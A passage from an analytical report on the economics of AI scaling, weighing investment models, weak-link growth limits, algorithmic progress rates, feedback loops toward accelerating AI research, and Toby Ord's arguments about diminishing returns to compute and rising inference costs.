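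Potlogea and Ho report that, under the model's default settings, the best amount to invest in 2025 would have been $25 trillion, or 24 per cent of gross world product. That is more than thirty times what the four big cloud companies expect to spend in 2026. In the model, the economy grows by more than 20 per cent a year when machines can do 30 per cent of all tasks, and by more than 30 per cent a year when they can do somewhere between 50 and 70 per cent. Potlogea and Ho call the default predictions, including growth of 23 per cent in 2027, far too aggressive to be plausible.

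They made three changes to the model to make its results less extreme: developers keep only part of the value of their research, investors don't know how much work AI will ever be able to do, and workers who lose their tasks never find others. With all three, growth still reaches 12 per cent a year when machines can do 40 per cent of tasks, and becomes explosive near full automation. The first two changes together lower the initial investment from 24 per cent of output to about 15 per cent.

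In GATE, most of the investment comes before AI has earned much, because the planner expects large returns later. Expected returns could therefore push AI spending well above 1 per cent of world output while the economy still grew at its ordinary rate. But real investors, unlike the planner, may have to persuade lenders and survive bad years. Potlogea and Ho can't fully explain why actual investment is so much lower than in the model. They think the gap is some evidence that the world is underinvesting, but it could as easily be evidence against the model. GATE assumes that enough compute and innovation will eventually let AI do any task, and that AI can replace people without extra equipment such as robots. An investor who doubts either assumption would spend much less. Progress in other technologies, which GATE leaves out, would make growth faster.

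### How much compute explosive growth would buy

Even explosive economic growth would not by itself pay for compute to keep growing at its recent rate. If AI investment stays at a constant share of output, it grows only as fast as the economy. With output growing 30 per cent a year and price-performance rising 1.4-fold a year, compute would grow 1.3 × 1.4 ≈ 1.8 times a year. That is faster than the 1.3 to 1.5 times a year that ordinary economic growth would support, but well short of the fourfold annual growth at OpenAI and the 2.5-fold growth across the industry.

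For compute to grow fourfold a year while AI's share of output stayed constant, the economy would have to grow almost threefold a year, or price-performance would have to improve about threefold. Otherwise, even with explosive economic growth, AI's share would have to rise 2.2-fold a year, going from 1 per cent to 10 per cent in just under three years. That is only about seven months later than if output grew at 5 per cent a year, so explosive growth would barely postpone the limit for a developer growing at OpenAI's pace. It would make more difference to the industry as a whole. If the industry's compute grew 2.5-fold a year, AI investment would take a little over seven years to reach a tenth of output, compared with a little over four if output grew at 5 per cent.

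Faster hardware progress would help much more. If price-performance kept improving 1.91-fold a year, as it did in 2025, and the economy grew 30 per cent a year, compute could grow about 2.5-fold a year (1.3 × 1.91) with no rise in AI's share of output. The industry could then sustain its present pace for as long as both conditions held.

Fourfold growth would need price-performance to improve about threefold a year. On a logarithmic scale, that is nearly three times as fast as the 49 per cent a year of 2023 to 2025. With β at 0.2, chip research would need nearly three times its present effort, and that effort would then have to grow by about 25 per cent a year. In theory, an industry with many automated engineers might manage this. But engineers still have to test new designs and build new factories, and doubling the number of researchers rarely doubles the pace of discovery. Better algorithms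 could also make up part of the difference without more chips.

### Weak links

The main economic objection is that growth depends on the tasks machines can't do. Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones developed this objection in a model that treats AI as the latest form of automation. The model allows explosive growth if AI fully automates both production and research. Short of that, essential tasks that are hard to improve can hold back the whole economy, which economists call a Baumol effect. As machines make some goods very cheap, people spend a growing share of their income on everything else, and growth comes to depend on the parts of the economy that improve slowly.

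Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, put numbers on the objection. They call the hard-to-improve tasks weak links. How much these matter depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. If σ is below 1, every task is essential, and even an infinite amount of some tasks leaves output finite. If machines become infinitely productive at tasks that account for a share s of the economy, and nothing else changes, output is multiplied by

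(1 / (1 − s))^(σ / (1 − σ))

Software makes up about 2 per cent of US GDP. Unlimited free software would raise GDP by about 2 per cent with σ at 0.5, and by less than 1 per cent with σ at 0.3, the value Jones and Tonetti prefer. Cognitive work that people could do from a computer might account for a third of GDP. Infinite productivity in all of that work would raise GDP by 50 per cent with σ at 0.5, and by a little under 20 per cent with σ at 0.3.

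Jones and Tonetti then simulated an economy in which new ideas lead to automation and automation leads to more ideas. In one version, machines keep improving as they have across American business since 1950, and economic growth rises only to 2.5 per cent a year by 2075. In the other, machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry. Growth then approaches 10 per cent a year by 2040, and output becomes infinite around 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. If a few per cent of tasks do, growth eventually falls to the rate at which people get better at their work, which Jones and Tonetti assume is 0.5 per cent a year.

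In the fast version, the combined feedback is about twice what an explosion requires, yet the explosion takes 40 years. Meeting an explosion condition is therefore a poor guide to the date, which also depends on the initial growth rate and how soon machines take over the remaining tasks. Jones and Tonetti start the fast version with economic growth of 4.2 per cent a year, whereas Davidson and colleagues match their simulation to AI technologies, which improve much faster than that.

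The objection applies to the explosion condition because the simplified sum above treats f as fixed. If research tasks are weak links too, then once computing power is plentiful, adding more helps research less and less, and f in effect shrinks. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, gives the example of a computer that inverts matrices very quickly while a person still has to decide which matrix to invert. He concludes that growth speeds up only when machines have taken over the vast majority of weak links, which delays the large gains.

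Davidson and colleagues reply that bottlenecks don't overturn their result if machines take over further tasks fast enough. Each new task that machines learn removes a weak link and raises f again. History gives this reply some support. Jones and Tonetti estimate that if American businesses had automated no further tasks after 1950, even with better machines for the old ones, 87 per cent of their productivity growth up to 2023 would not have happened. The estimate is shaky, however, because Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to judge which tasks machines were doing in each year, a method they call "heroic".

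Jones and Tonetti's gains are one-off increases in the level of output, so their effect on growth depends on how quickly they arrive. A gain of 19 per cent adds about 1.8 percentage points to yearly growth if it is spread over ten years, but about 19 points if it arrives in one. Growth rates in GATE are high partly because the model assumes that AI takes over tasks within a few years.

The value of σ matters at least as much. GATE's default setting corresponds roughly to a σ of 0.6, though it covers only substitution between labour tasks. In Jones and Tonetti's formula, that value raises the gain from automating a third of the economy from 19 per cent to 87 per cent. The gap is wider near full automation. If machines became infinitely productive at 95 per cent of the economy, output would grow 3.6-fold with σ at 0.3 and about a hundredfold with σ at 0.6. If capex stayed at a constant share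 of output, the smaller gain would pay for about two and a half years of capex growth at the hyperscalers' recent pace of 1.7-fold a year, and the larger one for less than nine years. To pay for AI's growth beyond that, machines would have to take over the last 5 per cent as well.

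## The view that better algorithms can take over from growing compute

If AI revenue can't fund AI's growth, spending on compute will eventually stop rising faster than the economy. On the third view, this would matter much less than the earlier calculations suggest, because cheaper chips and better algorithms raise effective compute even on a flat budget. In the modest version of this view, progress would slow but still be fast, while in the strong version AI systems would take over the work of improving algorithms and progress would speed up without any extra chips.

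### Progress on a flat budget

A common estimate is that algorithmic efficiency rises threefold a year. At that rate, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), a model that took 10,000 H100 chips to train in 2022 would take only about 1,000 two years later. Suppose that price-performance also rises 1.4-fold a year, which lies between the older estimate of 1.3 and the newer one of 1.49. On a constant budget, effective compute then grows

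3 × 1.4 = 4.2 times a year

and the time it takes to grow tenfold is

ln 10 / ln 4.2 ≈ 1.6 years

Training compute now grows about fivefold a year. Combined with better algorithms, this makes effective compute grow fifteenfold a year, so a tenfold increase takes about ten months. Freezing the budget would cut that pace roughly in half.

Counting better algorithms makes Nesov's long slowdown much shorter. The estimate of 22 years for a second 2,000-fold increase covers only computing power. If algorithms improve threefold a year, they multiply effective compute by roughly another 700 between 2022 and 2028. A second increase of the same total size, 2,000 × 700, would take about ten years on a flat budget.

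The faster algorithms improve, the less a spending limit slows progress. The table compares a flat budget with the present fivefold growth in training compute, again assuming a 1.4-fold yearly gain in price-performance.

| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | Months per tenfold increase in effective compute, at present | Months per tenfold increase, on a flat budget | Share of the present pace that remains |
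|---|---|---|---|
| 2× | 12 | 27 | 45% |
| 3× | 10 | 19 | 53% |
| 6× | 8 | 13 | 63% |
| 10× | 7 | 10 | 67% |

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) reached a similar result in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* by looking at capability directly. They put 179 models on a single scale, using the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index but different units. The best models improved by about 0.55 units a year, roughly the gap between OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. With training compute held fixed, better algorithms alone would have added about 0.3 units a year. Cheaper chips would raise this to about 0.35, a little under two thirds of the present pace. The estimate for algorithms alone is highly uncertain, with a plausible range of 0.1 to 0.5 units a year, so a freeze on training compute could remove most of the progress or very little of it.

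### How fast algorithms improve

The threefold figure comes from a 2024 paper by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, which used data from 2012 to 2023. The figure covers pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict large amounts of text, but not later stages such as reasoning training. Gundlach and colleagues also estimated about threefold a year, based on the falling prices of open models after removing the effect of cheaper hardware. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists both estimates alongside a 2025 guess of about fourfold from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive.

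More recent estimates are mostly higher. Ho, Denain and colleagues put the gain at about sixfold a year, with a range from no gain to fiftyfold. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of tenfold, with an 80 per cent interval of 2 to 50. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on the dangers of advanced AI, gives the highest estimates in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). Its analysis of models from 2023 to 2025 gives 16- to 60-fold a year, and its overall estimate, which takes other research into account, is about twentyfold, with an 80 per cent interval of 2 to 200.

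Part of the disagreement is about what to measure. MIRI estimates catch-up progress, meaning how quickly the compute needed for a capability falls after some developer has first reached it. Later developers know that the goal is achievable, and they can train a smaller model on the first model's answers, a technique called distillation. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 per cent of the abilities of Google's language model BERT with 3 per cent of the training compute, but it relied on BERT having already been trained. Catch-up rates measure how soon poorer developers can copy the leaders. The flat-budget calculation depends on the rate at which better methods push the leaders forward, which may be slower.

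The estimates are also statistically fragile. Ho, Denain and colleagues assume that a model's capability C depends on its training compute F as

C = k × ln F + b

where k is the benefit of extra compute and b is the quality of the algorithms and data. They estimated k from three families of Llama models, made by Meta, because the models in each family differ in size but share the same training methods. The average value was 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given capability fell by a factor of

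e^(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6

Because k is in the exponent, small errors in it have large effects. Estimates from the Llama 2 models alone give a fourfold yearly gain, while those from the Llama 3.1 models alone give a twentyfold gain, and each family has only four models. Ho and colleagues found the Llama 3.1 result suspicious but had no strong reason to leave it out.

MIRI uses a simpler method. For each of a dozen or so capability levels, it tracks the smallest amount of training compute that any model had needed to reach that level, and fits a line to the decline. The slopes range from about twofold to 30,000-fold a year. Their weighted average gives the 60-fold figure, and their median is 16-fold. Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind, who worked on the Ho and Denain paper, objected in the comments on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress* that the result depended heavily on two inefficient models, Llama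 3.1-405B and Grok 3. Without them, the weighted average fell to 44 and the median stayed at 16, and Shah withdrew that objection. He still thought that such a wide spread made the method unreliable, and that developers increasingly train models to do well on benchmarks, which inflates the gains. Both sides agreed that threefold a year is too low for catch-up progress.

It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from algorithms. DeepSeek-V3 appeared almost six years after GPT-2, so a tenfold yearly gain would make it about a million times more efficient. Epoch AI doubts that changes in model design can explain a gain that large, because the two models have fairly similar designs, and suggests that better training data accounts for a large part of it. Some of that data comes from larger models, and the calculation leaves out the compute used to train them.

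Simple comparisons still show that algorithms have improved quickly. OpenAI's small model gpt-oss-20b took about as much compute to train as GPT-3 but scores far higher on a standard test of general knowledge, which implies that algorithmic efficiency grew two- to fivefold a year. For the leading models, a range of three- to tenfold a year seems reasonable, and the conclusion about flat budgets changes little within it. If algorithms keep improving at their recent rate, progress would continue at between half and two thirds of its present pace.

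### The software feedback loop

So far the calculation treats the rate of algorithmic progress as given. If AI systems did the research themselves, better software would produce more and better researchers, who would improve the software again, a cycle called the software feedback loop. In Forethought's *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025), a rough research note from a group that studies the effects of advanced AI, the answer depends on r, the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles once. This number corresponds to 1/β in the explosion condition of Davidson and colleagues, so their β of about 1 for software means an r of about 1.

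Suppose a laboratory has done 100 units of research so far, and doubling its software's efficiency lets the same chips do twice as much research each month. If r is 1, the first doubling takes another 100 units of research and the second takes 200. The second doubling needs twice the work, but the laboratory now does research twice as fast, so it takes as long as the first.

If r is 2, software efficiency doubles each time cumulative research grows by a factor of √2, or about 1.41. Starting from 100 units of research, the first doubling takes 41 more units and the second takes 59. The second doubling needs 1.41 times as much research, but research capacity has doubled, so it takes only 71 per cent as long. If r is 0.5, cumulative research has to quadruple for each doubling. The first doubling takes 300 units and the second takes 1,200, which is four times as much research with twice the capacity,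 so the second takes twice as long.

The table shows how many months each doubling would take if the first took a year.

| r | First | Second | Third | Fourth | Fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12 | 24 | 48 | 96 | 192 |
| 1 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 1.2 | 12 | 10.7 | 9.5 | 8.5 | 7.6 |
| 2 | 12 | 8.5 | 6.0 | 4.2 | 3.0 |

If r is 2, the formula implies infinitely many doublings within about three and a half years. Forethought expects r to fall below 1 eventually as software approaches physical limits, so progress would follow an S-shaped curve and accelerate for only part of it. Progress might stop accelerating even earlier. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) argues that each round of improvement probably needs a minimum amount of time, in which case growth would settle at a steady exponential rate, though the speed of machines would set that rate.

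Forethought's evidence on r for software comes mainly from other areas of computing. Epoch AI's studies imply an r of about 1.4 for image recognition, 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming (a standard method of optimisation) and 3.5 for problem-solving programs. These studies measure only how much less computing the same task requires. Better software also lets AI do new tasks, which raises r, while a shortage of compute for experiments lowers it. Davidson and Houlden adjusted for both and estimated an r of 1.2, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6. Eth and Davidson gave a range of 0.5 to 2. Forethought concludes that the software loop has about a 50 per cent chance of producing accelerating progress by itself.

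The newer estimates of algorithmic progress might raise that figure. Eth and Davidson pointed out that existing estimates of r rely on the threefold figure from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, which is probably too low. If the same amount of research produced tenfold gains, software would double about twice as often, and r would be about twice as high. But if much of the measured gain came from growing compute, research effort contributed less and r would be lower.

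### Two loops through hardware

Forethought also considers two loops that involve chips. In the chip-technology loop, AI designs better chips, which run more and better AI. Past data suggest an r of about 5 for hardware research. Forethought assumes that thinking makes up 60 per cent of the inputs to that research, with equipment and similar inputs making up the rest, which reduces r to about 3. Better chips also allow developers to train more capable models, which roughly doubles r to 6. Forethought then lowers r to about 4 because the easiest improvements have already been made, and lowers it again because experts think current chip designs are approaching fundamental limits. It gives this loop about a 65 per cent chance of producing acceleration by itself.

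In the chip-production loop, robots build chip factories and more robots. Doubling the number of robots doubles what they can build, so r is about 1 even if the technology never improves, and any improvement in robots raises it. Scarce raw materials could lower it, though in the past innovation has more than made up for such shortages. Forethought puts the chance of acceleration at about 80 per cent. This is higher than for chip technology, even though the estimated r is lower, because the argument depends less on research continuing to succeed.

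When several loops run together, their values of r add up. Forethought therefore puts the chance of acceleration at about 75 per cent for software and chip technology combined, and about 90 per cent for all three loops. For these estimates, Forethought assumes that AI already does all the work of improving AI, and leaves out regulation and other human obstacles. It says the true odds are lower once these are taken into account.

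Better software and better chip designs help a developer whose budget has stopped growing, because they make the same budget go further. More chip factories require more investment, so the chip-production loop gets around a spending limit only if robots make factories much cheaper or earn enough to pay for them. The 50 and 75 per cent figures are therefore more relevant here than the 90 per cent figure.

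### Research without growing compute

Both versions of the view depend on research continuing at pace even if compute grows more slowly than it has, but none of the measured rates of algorithmic progress comes from such a period. Epoch AI points to a recent year in which models improved without much growth in training compute, but total research compute can keep growing while final training runs stay the same size.

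The modest version assumes that on a flat budget, algorithms would keep improving threefold a year while compute grew only 1.4-fold. The software loop version assumes more, because a growing number of automated researchers would have to share a roughly constant stock of chips. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) therefore uses a lower r than it would if compute and data grew along with research labour. Epoch AI's newsletter leans against an explosive software loop because of compute bottlenecks, but doesn't rule one out, and suggests that progress from better data may depend less on compute.

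If a shortage of compute cut the yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency from threefold to 1.5-fold, effective compute on a flat budget would take about three years to grow tenfold, instead of 1.6. Progress would then be just over a quarter as fast as it is now.

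## How much more compute each step in capability takes

Effective compute might still grow about fourfold a year on a flat budget. How much capability that adds depends on how much more compute each step takes than the one before. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord has argued in a series of essays since early 2025 that each step takes a large multiple, however developers use the compute, and that spending can't keep supplying such multiples for long. Most replies accept that inputs have grown exponentially, but value the results more highly than Ord does or expect costs to fall quickly.

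### A million times more compute

The series began with *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), published by Forethought. Ord starts from the scaling laws, which are formulas for how a language model's errors shrink as developers train it with more compute. During pre-training a model guesses each next word of a text, and its loss measures how bad the guesses are. OpenAI found in 2020 that loss falls as a small power of training compute:

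L = k × C^(−0.05)

where L is the loss, C is training compute and k is a constant. To halve the loss, a developer has to multiply compute by

2^(1/0.05) = 2^20 ≈ 1,050,000

In OpenAI's own chart, bringing the loss down from 6 to 3 took about a million times as much compute. Ord defines accuracy as the reciprocal of loss. By that measure, the compute needed rises with the 20th power of accuracy, the amount of training text with the 11th, and the size of the model with the 13th. Computer scientists rarely call a problem tractable if the resources it needs rise that steeply.

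Ord adds that better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given loss by a constant factor, about three each year, but do not change the exponent. Later research has found that some algorithmic gains grow with the size of the training run, which effectively improves the exponent. Even with the old exponent, the present fifteenfold yearly growth in effective compute would halve the loss in about five years, or in almost ten if spending stayed flat.

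### What a fall in loss is worth

Loss is roughly the negative logarithm of the probability that a model gives to the correct next word. A loss of 6 corresponds to a typical probability of about 0.25 per cent, and a loss of 3 to about 5 per cent. The model with a million times more compute therefore rates the correct word about twenty times as likely. That sounds better than halving the error, but neither figure measures whether the model can do a job.

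Much smaller falls in loss have had large effects. By Ord's count, GPT-3 took about 70 times as much compute as GPT-2, and GPT-4 about 70 times as much as GPT-3. With an exponent of 0.05, 70 times the compute lowers the loss by only 19 per cent, yet Ord calls each step a very perceptible leap.

The million-fold figure includes error that no model could remove, because text is never fully predictable. In *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026) consider only the error that training can remove. Using the scaling law from Chinchilla, a 2022 DeepMind study that revised OpenAI's results, they find that halving this error takes about 90 times as much compute. Compute grows that much in 1.7 years at the present pace, or in about three years on a flat budget.

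Ord reads the Chinchilla study as even worse news than OpenAI's, because the total loss falls ever more slowly as it nears its floor. The two readings are compatible. If the floor is 1.7 and a model's loss is 2.0, halving the removable part, the 0.3 above the floor, lowers the total by only 7.5 per cent. But in an interview with the careers charity 80,000 Hours, Ord described the million-fold figure as the extra compute needed to halve the error that remains. A listener could easily take that to mean the removable part, for which 90-fold is the better estimate.

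Ord concedes that financial returns may scale much better than loss does. Compute grows as the 20th power of accuracy, so a 1 per cent gain in accuracy takes 22 per cent more compute (1.01^20 ≈ 1.22). A developer should still pay for it if it raises the value of the model's work by more than 22 per cent, which might happen if, for example, customers can stop checking every answer.

OpenAI has published charts in which its compute and revenue both roughly tripled each year, and it presents the growth in compute as a cause of the growth in revenue. Ord doubts this in *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* (Tremlett and Ord, 2026). If compute drove revenue, the elasticity of revenue with respect to compute would have to be almost exactly 1 and stay there while OpenAI changed how it trained its models. He thinks it more likely that growing revenue determines how much compute OpenAI can afford.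 The charts can't show which way the causation runs, but they do show that revenue has so far grown about as fast as compute, even though adding compute reduces a model's loss only slowly.

### Longer reasoning and reinforcement learning

Ord thinks that the gains from pre-training began to slow around GPT-4.5, which OpenAI trained with ten times the compute of GPT-4. According to press reports, the company was disappointed with the model. Part of that disappointment was predictable, because a tenfold increase in compute is only a little over half of a 70-fold increase on a logarithmic scale. It should lower the loss by about 11 per cent.

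Developers had meanwhile found two other uses for compute. One is reinforcement learning, the method used to train models to reason. The other is letting the finished model reason for longer whenever someone uses it. Running a finished model is called inference.

In the interview, Ord compares extra pre-training to a longer education and extra inference to giving an employee more time for each task. A company pays for the education once but for the extra time on every task. He estimates that a developer that uses inference to replace a tenfold increase in pre-training makes every use of the model ten times more expensive. If GPT-6 had followed the old pattern, it would have had 10,000 times the compute of GPT-4, so reaching the same level through inference alone would make each use cost 10,000 times as much. In an extreme case, a preview version of OpenAI's o3 generated as much text as the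 *Encyclopædia Britannica* to solve a puzzle that a person would solve for less than $5.

Reinforcement learning looks even less efficient on Ord's figures. They come from two charts that OpenAI released with its first reasoning model, o1, showing the model's scores on a mathematics test. According to Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), which replies to Ord, using 100 times more compute for inference raised the score from about 20 to 80 per cent, or 30 points for each tenfold increase. Using 100 times more compute for reinforcement learning raised it from about 33 to 66 per cent, or roughly 16 points for each tenfold increase. At that rate, a 60-point gain takes almost four tenfold increases in reinforcement learning compute, which Ord rounds to 10,000 times as much.

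This is plausibly because in pre-training a model gets feedback on every word, whereas in reinforcement learning it may write thousands of words and then learn only whether the final answer was right. Ord estimates that a model can learn a thousandth to a millionth as much information per hour of training from reinforcement learning. Much of the benefit of reinforcement learning also comes from teaching models to make good use of longer answers, so customers have to pay for more inference to get the gains.

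Epoch AI agrees that the gains come largely with longer answers, but puts little weight on the 10,000 figure. OpenAI removed the numbers from the compute axis of both charts, and each chart has only a handful of data points. OpenAI also had little reason to economise at the time, because reinforcement learning was a small part of its training costs. In another study, one method of reinforcement learning improved more than twice as fast with compute as a standard method, though at a much smaller scale. The 10,000 figure is a weak basis for a forecast, because it would fall to about 100 if developers could double the slope for frontier models too. Reinforcement learning would then scale as well as inference.

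Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Ord for 80,000 Hours, made a broader objection. He said the people who expected gains from pre-training to stall were probably right, but pessimists about AI progress as a whole have mostly been wrong, because developers found other things to scale. Ord accepts that this could happen again, and compares it to Moore's law, the long-running trend towards smaller transistors, which engineers sustained through a succession of techniques that each improved quickly and then levelled off. But nobody can be sure the next technique will arrive on time, so he thinks people should expect less help from scaling than they have had since 2020. The record so far supports Wiblin, though it consists of only two such replacements, both within about two years.

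### What an agent costs per hour

Ord turned from test scores to practical work in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (2025). METR's time horizons show that AI agents can complete longer and longer tasks, but the headline figures don't include the cost of running the agents. To find the best each model can do, METR lets it use more compute until its performance stops improving. Ord therefore calculated an hourly cost by dividing the price of having a model do a task at the limit of its ability by the hours a skilled person would need for the same task. If that cost rises, the time-horizon trend increasingly shows what agents can do regardless of cost.

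His data come from a METR chart that plots time horizon against spending for several models and for human software engineers. The engineers cost about $120 an hour. At their most efficient task lengths, the models cost between 40 cents an hour (xAI's Grok 4 and Anthropic's Sonnet 3.5) and $40 an hour (o3). Beyond those lengths, each further dollar adds less to the time horizon. Grok 4 costs $13 an hour at the point where its performance starts to level off, and o3 costs $350 an hour at its full horizon of an hour and a half.

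GPT-5 costs about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 an hour on two-hour tasks. That is about $10 for the shorter task and $240 for the longer one, so a task less than three times as long costs about 25 times as much. An engineer would also charge $240 for the two hours, and GPT-5 fails at tasks of that length about half the time.

Ord found a weak but clear tendency for models with longer horizons to have higher hourly costs. He calls this moderate evidence that costs are rising exponentially. The chart covers few models. METR's prices for OpenAI's models were also still estimates, and the true costs may be several times lower. That would make GPT-5 much cheaper than an engineer even at two hours, but its costs would rise just as steeply.

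Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* points out that models use more compute partly because they take on larger tasks, and argues that most recent progress probably doesn't come from unsustainable spending on inference. A person would also charge more for a bigger job. Ord's hourly measure already allows for this because it divides by the length of the task, so the objection applies mainly to arguments based only on total bills. A more important problem, which Epoch AI notes, is that Ord considered only models that were at the frontier when they came out, so his comparison leaves out how much cheaper the same capability becomes afterwards.

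### The price of keeping up

Gundlach and colleagues combined benchmark results with archived prices from April 2024 to November 2025, counting all the words a model generates, including its reasoning. They found that the price of achieving a given score fell 5- to 10-fold a year, while the price of running the best available model on a benchmark rose 3- to 18-fold a year. Better models used so much more computing that they cost more to run even though computing got cheaper.

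Higher spending accounts for more of the progress in some subjects than in others. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, scores improved about half as fast when Gundlach and colleagues held the price of a run constant. The best models improved 14 per cent faster than models with a constant price in mathematics, and 12 per cent faster in software engineering. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning helped more in those two subjects without directly raising the cost of each run. However, the software sample has only 21 data points, and the estimate's margin of error is wide enough to allow for no fall in price.

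Epoch AI estimates that the cost of a given capability falls roughly five- to tenfold a year. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini generated about 43 million tokens to answer 27 per cent of the questions in FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics. By December, GPT-5.2 needed only 5 million to do the same. Each token cost more, so the total cost fell only about threefold in eight months, or about fivefold a year. If it initially costs $50,000 to have an AI do some job, a tenfold yearly fall could cut the price to $5,000 after a year and $500 after two. Epoch AI warns that part of the trend may be an illusion, because small models that learn from larger ones tend to do better on benchmarks than in real use.

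Both sides can therefore be right about the burden of inference costs. If the price of running the best model triples every year while the price of any given capability falls fivefold, a customer who can just afford today's best model will have to wait about eight months after next year's best model comes out to afford it. The customer then gets a year's worth of progress every 20 months. With an 18-fold rise and a tenfold fall, the wait after release would be 15 months. The price of any one capability soon falls, but anyone who always wants the best model pays more every year. That includes developers, because reinforcement learning requires running the newest models on huge numbers of problems. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* expects a shortage of compute to widen this gap, with frontier access becoming more expensive while ordinary users move to smaller models that will soon match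 today's best.

A broader price index shows a much slower fall. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) uses 21,024 list prices to estimate that, for models of equal capability, the price of a token fell about 40 per cent a year between January 2025 and July 2026, with a 95 per cent interval of 10 to 59 per cent. That is about a 1.7-fold fall each year, compared with a five- to tenfold fall for a given benchmark score. Much of the difference is probably because Zhu averages across the whole market, whereas most other studies follow the cheapest model that reaches a certain score. Prices per token also exclude any saving from shorter answers. The decline came in bursts when new models appeared, and the index didn't fall between January and July 2026.

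Customers care more about the price of a finished task, but the evidence on that is inconclusive. Zhu included a result per completed task in the first version of the paper, in August 2026, but withdrew it in the November revision. The main estimate is now that the price falls 38 per cent a year, but the interval runs from a 77 per cent fall to an 86 per cent rise, and two other versions of the index show rises. Zhu had counts of the tokens each model uses per task only from the summer of 2026 and had to apply them to earlier months. Emberson and Roodman of Epoch AI estimate that the cost of reaching a given level of performance has fallen about thirteenfold a year since 2023. Zhu's data include only 14 of the 87 models behind that estimate, which is too few to test it.

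### Has progress started to slow?

In February 2026, in the thread with Tremlett, Ord predicted a slight slowdown that year and "appreciable slowing in 2027+". He expected scaling's contribution to AI progress to fall by about half. He thought developers still had some room to scale because they could increase reinforcement learning about tenfold before it cost as much as pre-training, and perhaps tenfold again after that.

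By September 2026 the top score on the Epoch Capabilities Index was still rising as fast as before. This is mild evidence against even a slight slowdown in 2026, but it can't test a forecast about 2027.

Ord's prediction gives a rough idea of what to look for. Halving training compute's contribution on a logarithmic scale would reduce it from fivefold to about 2.2-fold a year, so effective compute would grow 6.7-fold a year instead of fifteenfold. If the index rises in proportion to the logarithm of effective compute, it would then gain about 10 points a year instead of 14. That four-point shortfall might not stand out after one year, since the top two models are already two points apart, but after two years it would be about eight points and hard to miss. Ord says, however, that the slowdown won't be a constant factor.

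Another participant asked Ord whether steady progress through 2026 would be evidence of a new source of gains. Ord replied that METR's time horizons might keep rising partly because of higher spending on inference. He also thinks benchmarks now overstate general progress, since reinforcement learning works best on tasks with answers that a computer can check. Both points are reasonable, but they make his forecast harder to refute. A fair test would have to track both capability scores and the cost of achieving them.

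### Linear or exponential gains

The same improvement can look like stagnation or explosive growth, depending on the measure. Fogelson and colleagues show this with a task of n steps, in which a model has to get every step right and fails at each with probability ε. The longest task it can complete with probability q is

n = ln q / ln(1 − ε) ≈ −ln q / ε

When errors are rare, halving a model's error rate roughly doubles the length of the tasks it can handle. The table applies the formula to a model whose error rate keeps falling tenfold.

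| Errors per step | Reliability in "nines" | Success on a 100-step task | Longest task at 50% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 | 0.003% | 7 steps |
| 1% | 2 | 37% | 69 steps |
| 0.1% | 3 | 90% | 693 steps |
| 0.01% | 4 | 99% | 6,931 steps |

If each row takes the same multiple of the previous row's compute, the number of nines rises linearly from row to row and the length of the longest task rises exponentially. Success on the 100-step task rises sharply at first and then barely rises, because it can't exceed 100 per cent. Most benchmark scores have an upper limit like this, but time horizons don't.

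The formula assumes that failures are independent, but real failures are not. In an earlier essay, Ord used a similar model in which an agent is equally likely to fail in each minute of a task. Under that model, an agent that can do 70-minute tasks half the time could do only one-minute tasks with 99 per cent reliability. A later analysis by Gus Hamilton, which Ord finds convincing, shows that the risk of failure per minute falls as a task goes on. Its estimates of the 99 per cent horizon differ from METR's by a factor of 20.

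Time horizons have also grown faster than the scaling law for pre-training implies. If halving errors takes 90 times the compute, then fifteenfold annual growth in effective compute would make the tasks models can complete only 1.5 times longer each year. The *International AI Safety Report* put the actual growth for some coding tasks at more than threefold a year. Reinforcement learning and longer reasoning may explain the difference, since they improve models in ways that the law for next-word prediction doesn't cover.

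How long high spending on AI can give a developer a lead also depends on whether the useful measure of capability has an upper limit. If it does, a developer that keeps increasing its spending pulls ahead for a while, but one with a flat budget eventually catches up as hardware and algorithms improve. This has already happened in chess, where a cheap smartphone can beat any human champion. Customers who need only near-perfect results on a fixed set of tasks will eventually have little reason to pay extra for the frontier, but the bigger spender can keep its lead if customers value ever-longer tasks.

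The Epoch Capabilities Index doesn't settle which description is right, because its scale is a statistical choice. Researchers can agree on how models rank but disagree widely about the distances between them. Zhu found this problem with a similar scale. Removing six benchmarks that might have leaked into training data barely changed the ranking of models (the correlation was 0.998), but it changed the distances between them, which roughly halved the estimated yearly fall in prices under two of the three statistical methods.

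Ord and his critics agree that the inputs to AI have grown exponentially. They disagree about whether to measure the gains by the capabilities index, which shows linear growth, or by time horizons, which show exponential growth. Fogelson and colleagues call revenue a "singularly important metric" because it shows what customers will pay for the gains and determines how long developers can afford to keep multiplying their compute.

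## How large a share of output AI investment can reach

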